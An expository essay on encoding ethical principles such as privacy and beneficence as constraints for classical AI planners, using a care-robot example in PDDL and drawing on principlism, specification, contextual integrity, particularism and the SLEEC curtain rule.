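# Turning ethical principles into rules for automated planners

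## What a classical planner does with its instructions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. The program that searches for such a sequence is called a planner. The same planner can route trucks, run a lift or direct a household robot, because everything specific to the task is in a description that people write beforehand.

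Anything people leave out of that description has no effect on the plan. Given only the goal of delivering medicine to a resident of a care home, a planner returns the most efficient route it can find. If that route leads into a bedroom where someone is undressed, the robot goes in, where a human carer would knock first. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, observe that carers who help someone dress ask permission and close the curtains as a natural part of the job. A planner includes these steps only if its description requires them. Principles such as privacy and beneficence (the duty to do people good) therefore have to become rules the planner can test. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, call ethics an underexplored area of automated planning and describe a prototype that uses a language model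 to draft such rules.

### The care robot

This example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the vocabulary. A care robot stands in a hall, holding a tablet of medicine. The resident who needs it is in the bedroom, undressed. The robot has three possible actions: enter the bedroom, hand over the tablet, and knock and wait at the door until the resident has dressed.

The planner works on a model of this scene made of predicates, which are properties or relations that are either true or false, such as "the resident is undressed" or "the robot is in the hall". A state specifies whether each predicate is true or false at one moment. Listing the true ones is enough, so the starting state is {robot in hall, robot holds tablet, resident undressed}.

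An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the predicates it makes true or false. Entering requires the robot to be in the hall and puts it in the bedroom. Handing over requires the robot to be in the bedroom with the tablet, and afterwards the resident has the tablet. Knocking and waiting requires the robot to be in the hall, and it makes "undressed" false. Each action also has a cost, a number that can stand for time, money or anything else the designer wants to keep low. Entering and handing over cost 1 each, and knocking and waiting costs 3 because the resident needs time to dress.

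The goal is a condition that the final state must meet. In this example, the resident must have the tablet. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) gives the standard formula for a single step. If Pre(a) ⊆ s, then action a turns state s into (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). The planner checks that the preconditions are among the true facts, removes the facts the action makes false, and adds the ones it makes true. Everything else stays as it was. Entering turns the starting state into {robot in bedroom, robot holds tablet, resident undressed}. Handing over the tablet then turns this state into {robot in bedroom, resident has tablet, resident undressed}. The goal is now true, and "resident undressed" is still true because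 neither action changed it.

### The same scene in PDDL

Most planners read such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A committee drew it up for a 1998 planning competition so that rival programs could work on the same problems. A PDDL description has two parts, usually in separate files. The domain file defines the predicates and actions, which stay the same from one delivery to the next. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal for one particular case. The care robot could use one domain file for every resident in the building, with a new problem file for each visit.

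Knocking and waiting looks like this in the domain file:

```
(:action knock-and-wait
  :parameters (?r - resident)
  :precondition (robot-in hall)
  :effect (and (not (undressed ?r))
               (increase (total-cost) 3)))
```

The question mark makes `?r` a variable, which the planner replaces with a particular resident. The last line uses the cost notation from the rules of the 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC-2008). Each action adds its cost to a running total, and the planner searches for a plan with a low total. The rules don't allow negative costs.

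Two conventions in the *PDDL* manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) matter a good deal for ethical rules. A fact persists until some action changes it, and anything the problem file does not list as true at the start counts as false, unless the domain explicitly switches this second convention off. If the person writing the problem file forgets the line saying that the resident is undressed, the planner treats the resident as dressed.

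### Why plan A wins

Two plans are worth comparing.

| Plan | Actions in order | Total cost | Resident undressed when the robot enters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | enter, hand over | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| B | knock and wait, enter, hand over | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | No |

Both plans reach the goal. Plan A has a cost of 2 and plan B has a cost of 5, so an optimal planner, which guarantees the lowest total cost, picks A. A satisficing planner accepts any valid plan, or looks for a low-cost one without guaranteeing the lowest cost. It might happen to return B, but a resident's privacy should not depend on luck.

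Lowering the cost of knocking cannot give plan B a lower total cost than plan A. If knocking cost nothing, plan B would total 2, the same as plan A, and costs cannot be negative. As long as entering costs the same whether or not the resident is dressed, adding a courteous step cannot lower a plan's total cost.

A classical planner treats the word "undressed" as a label and uses only the preconditions, effects and costs in which it occurs. A designer could rename the predicate `p17` throughout and get the same plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran nearly the same test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replacing every meaningful name in a set of planning tasks with a random string. The change made no difference to the classical planners. The language models, which draw on what words mean, did worse after the change. GPT-5 solved 152 of the 360 tasks,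 down from 205.

Klassen and colleagues treat this problem more generally, arguing that goals are often incomplete and that a plan that meets an incomplete goal can do damage along the way. They call any change not specified in the goal a side effect, and the simplest remedy they consider is to choose a plan with as few side effects as possible. They do not present this count as a measure of harm, and they go on to measures based on what other agents can still achieve afterwards. In the care-robot example, minimising the number of side effects does not prevent the bad outcome. Plan A moves the robot and takes the tablet out of its grip. Plan B does the same and also changes "undressed" from true to false, which adds a side effect. The planner would therefore still choose plan A and walk in on the resident. Plan A is bad because the robot is in the room while the resident is undressed, and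 somebody has to tell the planner that this combination matters.

### What the model takes for granted

The planner in the example is a classical planner, the simplest and most studied kind. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) lists the assumptions that make a planner classical. Later arguments about ethical rules depend on three of them.

The first is full knowledge. The planner has the true starting state, including whether the resident is dressed, even though the robot is on the far side of a closed door. The second is that effects are certain. Knocking and waiting always results in a dressed resident, although a real resident might be asleep or hard of hearing. The third is that the robot is the only agent. No nurse arrives first with the tablet, and the model treats even the resident's getting dressed as an effect of the robot's knock.

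These assumptions greatly simplify a care home, but they make the example easy to compute because a plan and a starting state then determine every later state. Nau grants that most real environments violate the assumptions but argues that a classical model can still be useful if the resulting errors are rare and have no severe consequences. Whether walking in on someone counts as severe is an ethical judgement, and how a modelling error affects a rule depends on the case.

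### Principle, rule and encoded constraint

The word "rule" has several meanings in this field, and it helps to distinguish them. Privacy is the example throughout.

An ethical principle, such as "respect residents' privacy", is a general statement of what matters morally. This example names no action, and a planner cannot use it because no predicate in the domain file corresponds to respect.

An ethical rule forbids, requires, penalises or favours something when a condition the planner can test is met. An example is "The robot must not enter a bedroom while the person in it is undressed." A nurse could read and dispute this rule, but each of its parts also has a counterpart in the planner's model, where entering is an action and "undressed" is a predicate. Published rules for care robots are similar. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to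 Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, quote one requiring a robot to open the curtains on request, but to refuse and explain why if the user is undressed.

An encoded constraint is a rule in a form the planner can process. One way to encode the bedroom rule is to add `(not (undressed ?r))` to the preconditions for entering, where `?r` is the resident whose bedroom it is. Plan A then fails at its first step, and plan B ranks highest among the plans left. A designer could also attach a penalty to the unwanted action, which discourages it without ruling it out.

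The extra precondition is a slightly odd fit for PDDL, which Ghallab and colleagues meant to express the "physics" of a domain: what exists, what actions are possible and what they do. The robot is physically able to enter while the resident is undressed, but the new precondition represents this impermissible action as impossible. This is convenient because the planner handles both in the same way. However, a person reading the file later cannot tell from that line alone whether it records a physical constraint or an ethical rule.

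Meaning can be lost at each step. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that, in the step from principle to rule, a set of privacy rules makes certain key features of privacy workable but does not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. The bedroom rule does not stop the robot from announcing through the door which medicine it has brought. Errors in the step from rule to constraint can be harder to notice. If the rule had been that the robot must not *be* in the bedroom while the resident is undressed, the precondition on entering would be an adequate encoding for this delivery. It would fail in a larger domain where the robot also helps people undress, because the robot could enter while the resident is dressed and stay while they undress.

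Different people tend to be competent at different steps. Casadei and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the norms separate from the system's design, so that experts who cannot program can write the rules and developers can implement them. However, someone then has to check that the code correctly implements what the experts wrote.

### Why use a planner at all

Language models can now compete with classical planners at finding plans. In the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks when they kept their ordinary names, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. Language models also have some grasp of the reasons behind social rules, such as knocking on a bedroom door. Where rules are concerned, the case for a classical planner therefore rests on checking rather than on being better at finding plans.

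The model is explicit, so anyone who can read PDDL can look up what the robot can do, what each action changes, and which constraints apply. The plan is also explicit, and it exists before the robot moves, so a reviewer can find a broken rule before the robot acts on it. For plan B, the reviewer can write down the state after each action and confirm that "undressed" is false by the time the robot enters. A program can do the same for plans hundreds of steps long.

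Part of this advantage carries over to plans from other sources. Language models guarantee neither soundness (returning only valid plans) nor completeness (finding a plan whenever one exists). Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan from a language model through VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL description, and discarded those that failed. The same check would work for an ethical rule written into that description. If a language model proposed plan A, VAL would reject it at the first step.

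A checker cannot supply completeness, which matters when a rule conflicts with a goal. Suppose the care robot's bedroom rule is in force, but knocking and waiting have been deleted from the domain. The robot is in the hall and can only proceed by entering, which the rule blocks. A complete planner quickly exhausts the possibilities and establishes that no acceptable plan exists. The staff then know that they have to bring the tablet themselves or reconsider the rule. If a language model returns no valid plan, they cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the model missed a solution. The difference is smaller on large problems, where a classical planner can run out of time or memory before it finds a plan or proves that none exists. Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved with half an hour and 8 gibibytes of memory for each.

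All of these checks compare a plan with the encoded constraint, so they can establish that the robot will not enter while `undressed` is true. Searching the model cannot determine whether privacy requires this in this bedroom, where the resident may need the tablet urgently, because that is a question about the principle itself.

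## What beneficence and privacy leave undecided

Beneficence and privacy have fairly exact definitions, which come mostly from medical ethics and debates over personal data. These definitions help decide which principle a case falls under, but they rarely settle what a robot should do.

### Beneficence and its neighbours

In 1978 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which named three basic principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A year later the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the founding text of an approach that critics later named principlism. *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) describes the approach as grouping moral principles under four headings. Respect for autonomy means respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions.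 Nonmaleficence means not causing harm. Beneficence covers providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice covers distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, a principle of beneficence states an obligation to act for other people's benefit and to help them further their important and legitimate interests, often by preventing or removing harm. The principle concerns actions, while benevolence is the character trait of being disposed to act this way, so a planner can return a beneficent plan without being benevolent.

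A robot that stays on its charger all day complies with nonmaleficence because it injures nobody, but it doesn't help anyone. To comply with a duty of beneficence, its planner has to add helpful actions to the plan, not just leave out prohibited ones. Helping takes time, and nobody can help everyone at once, so the duty leaves open whom to help first.

When the resident refuses the tablet, beneficence conflicts with respect for autonomy. Concern for the resident's health is a reason to persuade them, or even to crush the tablet into the soup, while respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal. Overriding someone's known choice for their own good is called paternalism, and philosophers disagree about whether it is ever justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all of them would insist on at least four conditions: the person faces a substantial and preventable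 harm, the action will probably prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive action would do. Meeting all four conditions does not by itself show that the action is right.

Philosophers have also tried to say when helping is a duty rather than just admirable. On one influential proposal, a person must help when someone else risks a significant loss to a basic interest, the help is necessary and likely to work, it brings no significant risk or burden to the helper, and the benefit outweighs whatever burden remains. To write these conditions into a domain file, somebody would still have to decide how likely is "likely" and which losses are "significant". The clause about the helper's burdens is even harder to apply to a robot, which has no projects or safety of its own to protect. When it stops to help one resident, the burden falls on the residents who are waiting,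 and the proposal doesn't specify whether that counts.

### Privacy, secrecy and confidentiality

Beauchamp lists privacy among the more specific rules, next to truthtelling, confidentiality and fidelity, rather than as one of the four headings. Writers on AI usually treat it as a principle. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), surveyed 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies, and found privacy in 47 of them, beneficence in 41 and nonmaleficence in 60. They also found that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, whom they bind and how to put them into practice, so the documents agree less than the counts suggest. Whether privacy is a rule or a principle, "respect privacy" is general enough that it has to be made more specific, just as "do good" does.

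The care robot can invade a resident's privacy without revealing a secret or breaching confidentiality. People often treat privacy as secrecy, which depends on how few others know something. Confidentiality is narrower and means the duty of someone who has received information not to pass it on. Suppose everyone in the home knows that the resident needs help with dressing. A robot that walks in while the resident is undressed invades the resident's privacy, even though it reveals no secret and betrays no confidence.

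The textbook chapter *Privacy and Confidentiality* quotes the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which distinguishes four forms of privacy: physical (personal space), informational (personal data), decisional (personal choices) and associational (family and other intimate relations). The rule against entering the bedroom protects physical privacy. A robot that calls out the name of the medicine through the closed door follows that rule but breaches informational privacy. Listing "privacy" as a requirement leaves open which of these forms the robot must protect.

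### Why the rule does not follow from the principle

The gap between principle and rule can be put as a short argument.

1. A principle such as beneficence names a good to pursue or protect.
2. A rule for a planner needs a condition, an agent, an action and any exceptions.
3. The principle alone does not fix these.
4. So whoever writes the rule adds a judgement that the principle did not contain.

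Most of the dispute is over step 3. One reason to accept it is that a single principle can support conflicting rules. Townsend and colleagues start from the norm of dignity in adult care. They place a duty to ensure users' privacy under its legal side, and they suggest arranging rooms for easy movement, for example by leaving doors open, under its empathetic side. On a corridor of bedrooms, a robot cannot always do both, because protecting privacy can mean closing a door.

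Zhong and colleagues describe a passenger in a self-driving car who needs urgent medical attention and would reach hospital sooner by an unauthorised shortcut. The emergency may justify taking it. Beneficence also applies on a leisure trip, where the same shortcut would save time, but following the traffic rules may then be preferable because it avoids unnecessary risk.

The shortcut benefits the passenger in both cases, but the cases differ in how large that benefit is compared with the risk to other people. A designer might therefore write: "The car may take an unauthorised shortcut if the passenger needs urgent medical attention." This rule leaves open whether the passenger's word is enough to establish urgency or the car needs confirmation from a doctor by telephone. "Unauthorised" might cover an empty bus lane, a private road and a street full of schoolchildren. "Must" could also be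 a better word than "may" when the passenger is losing consciousness.

A utilitarian would object that beneficence does settle the matter if it means, as it did for John Stuart Mill, choosing the action with the best balance of happiness over unhappiness for everyone affected. The car could then compare totals, but its inputs would include a value for ten minutes of a sick person's time and a value for a small chance of hitting a cyclist. Someone has to choose those values, and they are as open to dispute as the rule would have been. Reading beneficence this way is also a choice, since Beauchamp and Childress reject any single ultimate principle.

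More facts would not close the gap either. Beauchamp makes this point with a case in which one person cannot survive without another's bone marrow. No number of facts about the two people implies that the second ought to donate without a premise about what people owe each other. Similarly, the passenger's blood pressure and the traffic on the side road can matter a great deal, but only once a rule makes them relevant.

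### Deduction, balancing and specification

Deduction is the most obvious way to get from a principle to a rule, but it needs premises that the principle doesn't supply, and it copes badly with conflict. Suppose privacy must be respected, and entering a bedroom while someone is undressed fails to respect it. It follows that the robot must not enter, but the second premise came from somebody's understanding of bedrooms. If privacy and beneficence are both exceptionless, and the undressed resident needs the tablet at once, the robot can deduce both that it must go in and that it must not. Beauchamp accordingly describes particular rules as supported by principles, "though not deduced from" them. In a later essay, *The Nature of Applied Ethics* (2003), Beauchamp adds that principles seem to need supplements such as model cases, empirical data and the experience of organisations.

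The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a way to handle conflicts between duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, beneficence and not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, which means it binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a particular case. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident, but the promise still counts for something, and the friend is owed an explanation. Ross did not think that any formula could rank the duties in advance, so one has to judge each case. Beauchamp and Childress credit him with more influence on their work than any other recent moral theorist, and their principles are also prima facie.

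Balancing handles the shortcut well, because the duty to help the passenger outweighs the duty to avoid risk in the emergency but not on the leisure trip. It also explains why an ambulance driver should slow down at a crossing, since the outweighed duty still applies. Its weakness for planning is that it relies on someone who can see the whole case and judge it at the moment of decision. A planner cannot make that judgement, so a designer would have to weigh the duties beforehand and record the result as penalties or as a ranking of rules.

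The third account is specification, which Henry Richardson proposed in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). It changes the norm itself, making it more definite until it fits the case, which may remove the conflict. Richardson set conditions to distinguish specifying a norm from replacing it. Anything that satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one. The specific norm must add substantive detail about what to do, where, when, how, why, by whom or to whom. These additions must be relevant to the original norm.

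Beauchamp gives the example of a physician who also does research. The physician owes future patients new knowledge and present patients the best available care, and these obligations can conflict. One specification keeps the roles apart by forbidding physicians to use their own patients as research subjects. This settles many cases, but sometimes everyone, including the patients, is better off if the same physician fills both roles. Beauchamp therefore specifies again, allowing the double role only if the physician fully discloses it to the patients, along with any conflict of interest. The duty to disclose was not in either of the original obligations, and Beauchamp openly describes adding it as "invention."

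A specified rule for the car might be "When a passenger needs urgent medical attention, the car may use a road closed to general traffic to reach a hospital, provided nobody is walking on it." Each clause answers one of Richardson's questions, and a reviewer can dispute each clause separately. For planning, specification has an advantage over balancing because the judgement is written down before the car sets off.

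It is still a judgement, and Richardson's conditions would allow many rival specifications. To choose between them, Beauchamp relies on what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and confident judgements about particular cases until they support one another. A rule that let the car run people down in a market to save a patient two minutes would conflict with judgements almost everyone holds, so it would have to be rejected. Sometimes the principle is revised instead. Townsend and colleagues, who apply Richardson's method to robots, warn that application "always involves judgement" and can change even people's most fundamental commitments.

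In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the engineering philosopher Ibo van de Poel turns specification into a document designers can work from. He arranges a project's commitments in a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. His main example is housing for laying hens. The value of animal welfare leads to norms such as enough living space, which lead to requirements such as a minimum area per hen. Each lower level specifies the one above it and exists for its sake.

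For the care robot, the value would be privacy, the norm would be that nobody sees a resident undressed without permission, and the requirement would be that `undressed` is false when the robot enters. Writing down all three levels lets a reader tell an ethical precondition from a physical one, which the PDDL file alone does not. It also shows that the requirement mistakenly omits the norm's exception for permission, so the robot will stay out even when a resident who is dressing calls it in.

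### Privacy as appropriate flow

The most developed specification of informational privacy is contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She was responding to public surveillance, which the usual legal principles handled poorly. *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009) summarises those principles as limiting intrusion by government agents, restricting access to sensitive information and protecting private places. A company that films shoppers in the street and combines the footage breaches none of them. Nissenbaum instead asked whether information flows in a way that suits the setting in which people gave it.

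Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* summarises the theory's present form, in which a privacy norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). Two things the care robot might do with the same fact show how these parameters work.

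| Parameter | Robot reports to the nurse | Robot calls through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Robot | Robot |
| Recipient | Nurse on duty | Anyone in the corridor |
| Subject | Resident | Resident |
| Information type | Name of the medicine | Name of the medicine |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | None |

A rule that marked the medicine's name as secret would block both the report and the announcement, and a rule that marked it as harmless would allow both. Contextual integrity can allow the report and forbid the announcement because the recipient and the terms differ. Confidentiality is one of several transmission principles. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, also list consent, notice (telling the subject that the information has passed) and reciprocity, as between friends who confide in each other.

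Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, put parts of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They needed one because privacy norms often depend on what happened earlier, such as whether a patient consented, or on what must happen later, such as telling the patient. Their norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. An acceptable transmission satisfies at least one applicable positive norm and every applicable negative one:

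(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻)

US health privacy law, known as HIPAA, contains both positive and negative norms. One positive norm permits a hospital to disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm adds that disclosing psychotherapy notes also requires the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions. Under the formula, any transmission that no positive norm covers is a violation. Classical planning has the opposite default, since a planner may use any action the model does not rule out.

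Datta and colleagues, who developed the 2006 logic further, give a simplified norm modelled on HIPAA. With plainer names for its parts, it reads as follows for every sender s, recipient r, message m, subject q, information type i and time n:

```
sends(s, r, m, n) ∧ about(m, q, i)  →
     ¬health_info(i)
  ∨  (doctor_of(r, q, n) ∧ purpose(m, treatment))
  ∨  ∃e. (e < n ∧ agreed(q, s, r, i, e))
```

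In the first line, s sends r a message that carries information of type i about q. The arrow means "implies", so when this happens, at least one of the three lines below it must be true: the information is not protected health information, r is q's doctor at that time and the purpose is treatment, or q consented to this transmission at some earlier time e. Temporal logic can express the last condition with a single operator meaning "at some point in the past", but the later version writes the times out.

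Suppose the robot calls out the medicine's name and a visitor in the corridor hears it. The first alternative fails if the home classes medication as protected health information, and the second fails because the visitor is not the resident's doctor. Unless the resident agreed beforehand, the third also fails and the announcement breaches the norm, as it should.

With the nurse as recipient, the norm gives a worse answer. A nurse is not the resident's doctor, so without earlier consent the robot may not tell the nurse which medicine it delivered, although HIPAA itself allows disclosure for the treatment activities of any health care provider. The consent line is too permissive, because consent from ten years ago satisfies it even if the resident has since withdrawn it. Datta and colleagues meant the norm as an illustration, so these are not criticisms of the formalisation of the whole HIPAA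 privacy rule that they and their co-workers produced. But the example shows that a precise norm can still be wrong about who should receive information.

Applying the formula also still requires some human judgement. Datta and colleagues leave a human expert to decide the purpose of a message and to assess beliefs, such as a hospital's suspicion that a patient died through a crime. Their program checks as much of a policy as the records allow and returns the remaining conditions for a person to decide. This works because each basic statement can be true, false or unknown, whereas anything omitted from a PDDL problem file is normally taken to be false.

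Contextual integrity also needs a source for its norms. *GoldCoin* (2024), a project that trains language models to apply privacy law, takes them from statutes on the ground that social expectations are subjective and hard to define. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) instead turns users' expectations into logical rules. With either source, the theory can seem too conservative. If a home's staff have always discussed residents' medication over lunch, the theory appears to permit it because it is the custom there. The usual reply, which Radics outlines, is that existing practice is only a starting point and should be compared with its alternatives in terms of harm, autonomy, equality and other values. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the hardest part of the question to be settled by balancing those values.

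### Are the principles only headings?

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a critical term. They argued that the four principles are chapter headings that remind people what to think about, with no underlying theory to determine what follows. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, reviews the fuller version of this critique that they later wrote with Charles Culver. In their view, specifying the principles makes the problem worse, because each hospital decides for itself what "autonomy" means and no impartial procedure distinguishes a legitimate interpretation from a convenient one.

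Beauchamp and Childress concede much of this. They agree that unspecified principles mainly sort and organise moral concerns, and Beauchamp points out that they had insisted on specific rules since their first edition. He adds that no system of principles or rules could foresee every conflict or resolve it mechanically, so his critics' own rules have the same limitation.

Gert's alternative is worth trying on the shortcut. One first describes the case using only morally relevant features that anyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everybody knew that this kind of conduct was allowed in such cases. If all moral agents would favour allowing it, the conduct is strongly justified. If none would, it is unjustified, and if they would disagree, it is controversial. Once everyone knows that a reported emergency opens the side road, some people in a hurry will falsely report one,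 a problem that is easy to miss when considering a single passenger. A designer could respond by requiring confirmation from an emergency service. But people may disagree about how to weigh the abuse against the lives saved, and the result is then "controversial", which a planner cannot use.

Gert and his colleagues also accused principlism of mixing moral rules, which everyone must follow, with moral ideals, which people are only encouraged to follow. They class most of beneficence as an ideal. Beauchamp and Childress answer that even Gert accepts a duty to help when a child collapses in one's arms, and that health professionals have positive duties because of their role. The second answer suits a care robot. Strangers may have no duty to bring a resident a tablet, but the care home has undertaken to do it and uses the robot to do so. A designer still has to decide which helpful actions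 the robot must perform and which are merely desirable, because a planner treats goals and preferences differently.

Annoni thinks that these replies explain how principles acquire content but not why anyone should accept the result. Professionals who specify a principle for their own work may sincerely specify it to suit themselves. The objection also has some force for robots, since a manufacturer that defines privacy as "no recording without a notice on the wall" has specified the principle in a way that demands little of the manufacturer. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that the problem is deeper, because both specification and balancing depend on a view of what is good and bad for people, which principlism does not supply. The principles may still be useful for finding what a rule should address, but citing one is poor evidence that the rule is right.

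### Open texture and particularism

Specific rules can also leave cases undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, and a dictionary cannot settle the question. Hart called this the open texture of rules and attributed it to two human limits. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises.

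The term "undressed" is similarly open to interpretation. A resident in a hospital gown that opens at the back might or might not count as undressed. Whoever fills in the problem file, or designs the sensor that does, decides such borderline cases, perhaps without noticing, because the predicate must be set to true or false before the planner begins its search.

Hart thought that rules still guide most cases, which fall in the settled core, and that officials should use discretion at the edges with the rule's purpose in view. The large settled core is encouraging for planners, since most deliveries are routine. But discretion at the edges requires someone who knows the rule's purpose and is present when an unusual case arises.

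Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argued that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it. Dancy thinks that reason vanishes if you learn that they stole the book from a library. Ross would say that the duty to return it keeps its usual weight but something else outweighs it. Dancy thinks there may be nothing left to outweigh, and he concludes that no finite list of principles can capture what matters morally.

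If the resident is undressed, that is usually a reason for the care robot to stay out. But if the resident has fallen and is lying on a cold floor, being undressed is a reason to go in quickly, because the resident is losing heat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the standard reply from generalists, who think morality rests on principles. Good judges move from the ordinary features of a case to a moral verdict. Generalists argue that this ability would be mysterious unless the judges had at least an implicit grasp of regularities connecting the two, and principles state such regularities. Particularists deny that the skill requires grasping such regularities, and the dispute remains open.

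Rule-writers can partly avoid taking sides by using rules with defeaters, or "unless" clauses. Townsend and colleagues, drawing partly on Dancy, distinguish two ways a reason can fail. A contrary reason may rebut it, as when the resident needs urgent help. Or something may undercut it by breaking its link to the conclusion, as when the resident has told the robot that it may come in during dressing. A particularist would answer that the list of defeaters is never complete.

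In a classical planning model, though, the list can in one sense be completed. The delivery example has five predicates: robot in hall, robot in bedroom, robot holds tablet, resident has tablet and resident undressed. These allow at most 2⁵ = 32 states, and with three actions there are at most 96 combinations of state and action. A committee could complete the list by giving a verdict on each combination. Yet none of the 96 entries would mention a fall, because the model has no predicate for it. Dancy's argument therefore bears less on the number of rules than on the choice of predicates, which people make before they write any rules.

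## Writing the rules by hand

Writing a rule for a robot requires knowing what the robot can sense and do. The engineers who know this are seldom the people who know what good care requires. Townsend and colleagues designed a procedure that brings the two groups together. They call the resulting rules SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them, and demonstrate the procedure on a robot that helps people dress at home. They offer it as a "proof of concept" that sets aside many questions of feasibility.

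### From principles to a draft rule

The participants should include users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, ethicists, lawyers and community leaders. Townsend and colleagues think that wide consultation makes the rules legitimate, but they don't expect it to settle every dispute. Some discussions only clarify where people disagree, and the group then needs a policy for going ahead anyway.

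The work has five stages:

1. The group picks the principles that matter for this robot in this setting, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and religious or cultural texts. For the dressing robot, these include beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and privacy, in no order of priority.
2. Roboticists explain what the robot can perceive and do. The group then finds a concrete stand-in, or proxy, for each principle and connects it to these capabilities. The user's instructions, for example, are a proxy for autonomy, and voice recognition lets the robot receive them. Each connection can suggest a draft rule.
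3. The group looks for ways in which following the draft could harm one of the principles.
4. If two principles conflict, the group decides which matters more in this context.
5. The group writes its decision into the rule as a defeater, rates how severely the new rule affects each principle, and returns to stage 3 with the longer rule.

The group stops when another round would no longer increase its confidence in the rule. The second stage can change the robot as well as the rules. For instance, a camera-based motion sensor raises privacy concerns that an infrared sensor mostly avoids.

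### The curtain rule

In the first draft of the best-known rule produced by this procedure, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy. But the robot helps people dress, so the user may be undressed when they ask, and neighbours could see in.

Townsend and colleagues therefore add a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. In the next round, they notice that a user may become very upset if the robot refuses an instruction. They rate this harm as severe and add a second defeater. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

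| Clause | Principles it serves | Principles it sets back |
|---|---|---|
| When the user asks, open the curtains | Autonomy | Privacy, if the user is undressed |
| Unless the user is undressed: keep them closed and say why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless the user is highly distressed: open them | Psychological health, autonomy | Privacy |

The last clause is the easiest to dispute. Someone in great distress may misjudge who can see in and regret the decision an hour later. The clause also leaves out a compromise. The robot controls the lights too, so at night it could switch them off before opening the curtains. Townsend and colleagues do mention darkness as a possible further defeater, though.

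### What "unless" means

According to Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not itself forbid opening them when the user is undressed. They compare it with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Listeners infer that Ana will be absent if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely. Most people would infer a ban from the curtain sentence in the same way, but a programmer who wants that ban has to write it explicitly.

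Troquard and colleagues follow the logician W. V. O. Quine in reading "unless" as "if not". They add a second form for rules that also state what to do in the exceptional case. In their notation, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then":

```
φ unless ψ                    =   ¬ψ → φ
φ unless ψ, in which case χ   =   (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)
```

For the curtain rule, let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible obligations are *o*, to open the curtains, *n*, not to open them, and *s*, to say why. Applying the second form twice gives:

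```
(a ∧ d → o)  ∧  (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s)  ∧  (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)
```

If the user is dressed, the robot must open the curtains. If the user is undressed and calm, it must leave them closed and explain. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, it must open them.

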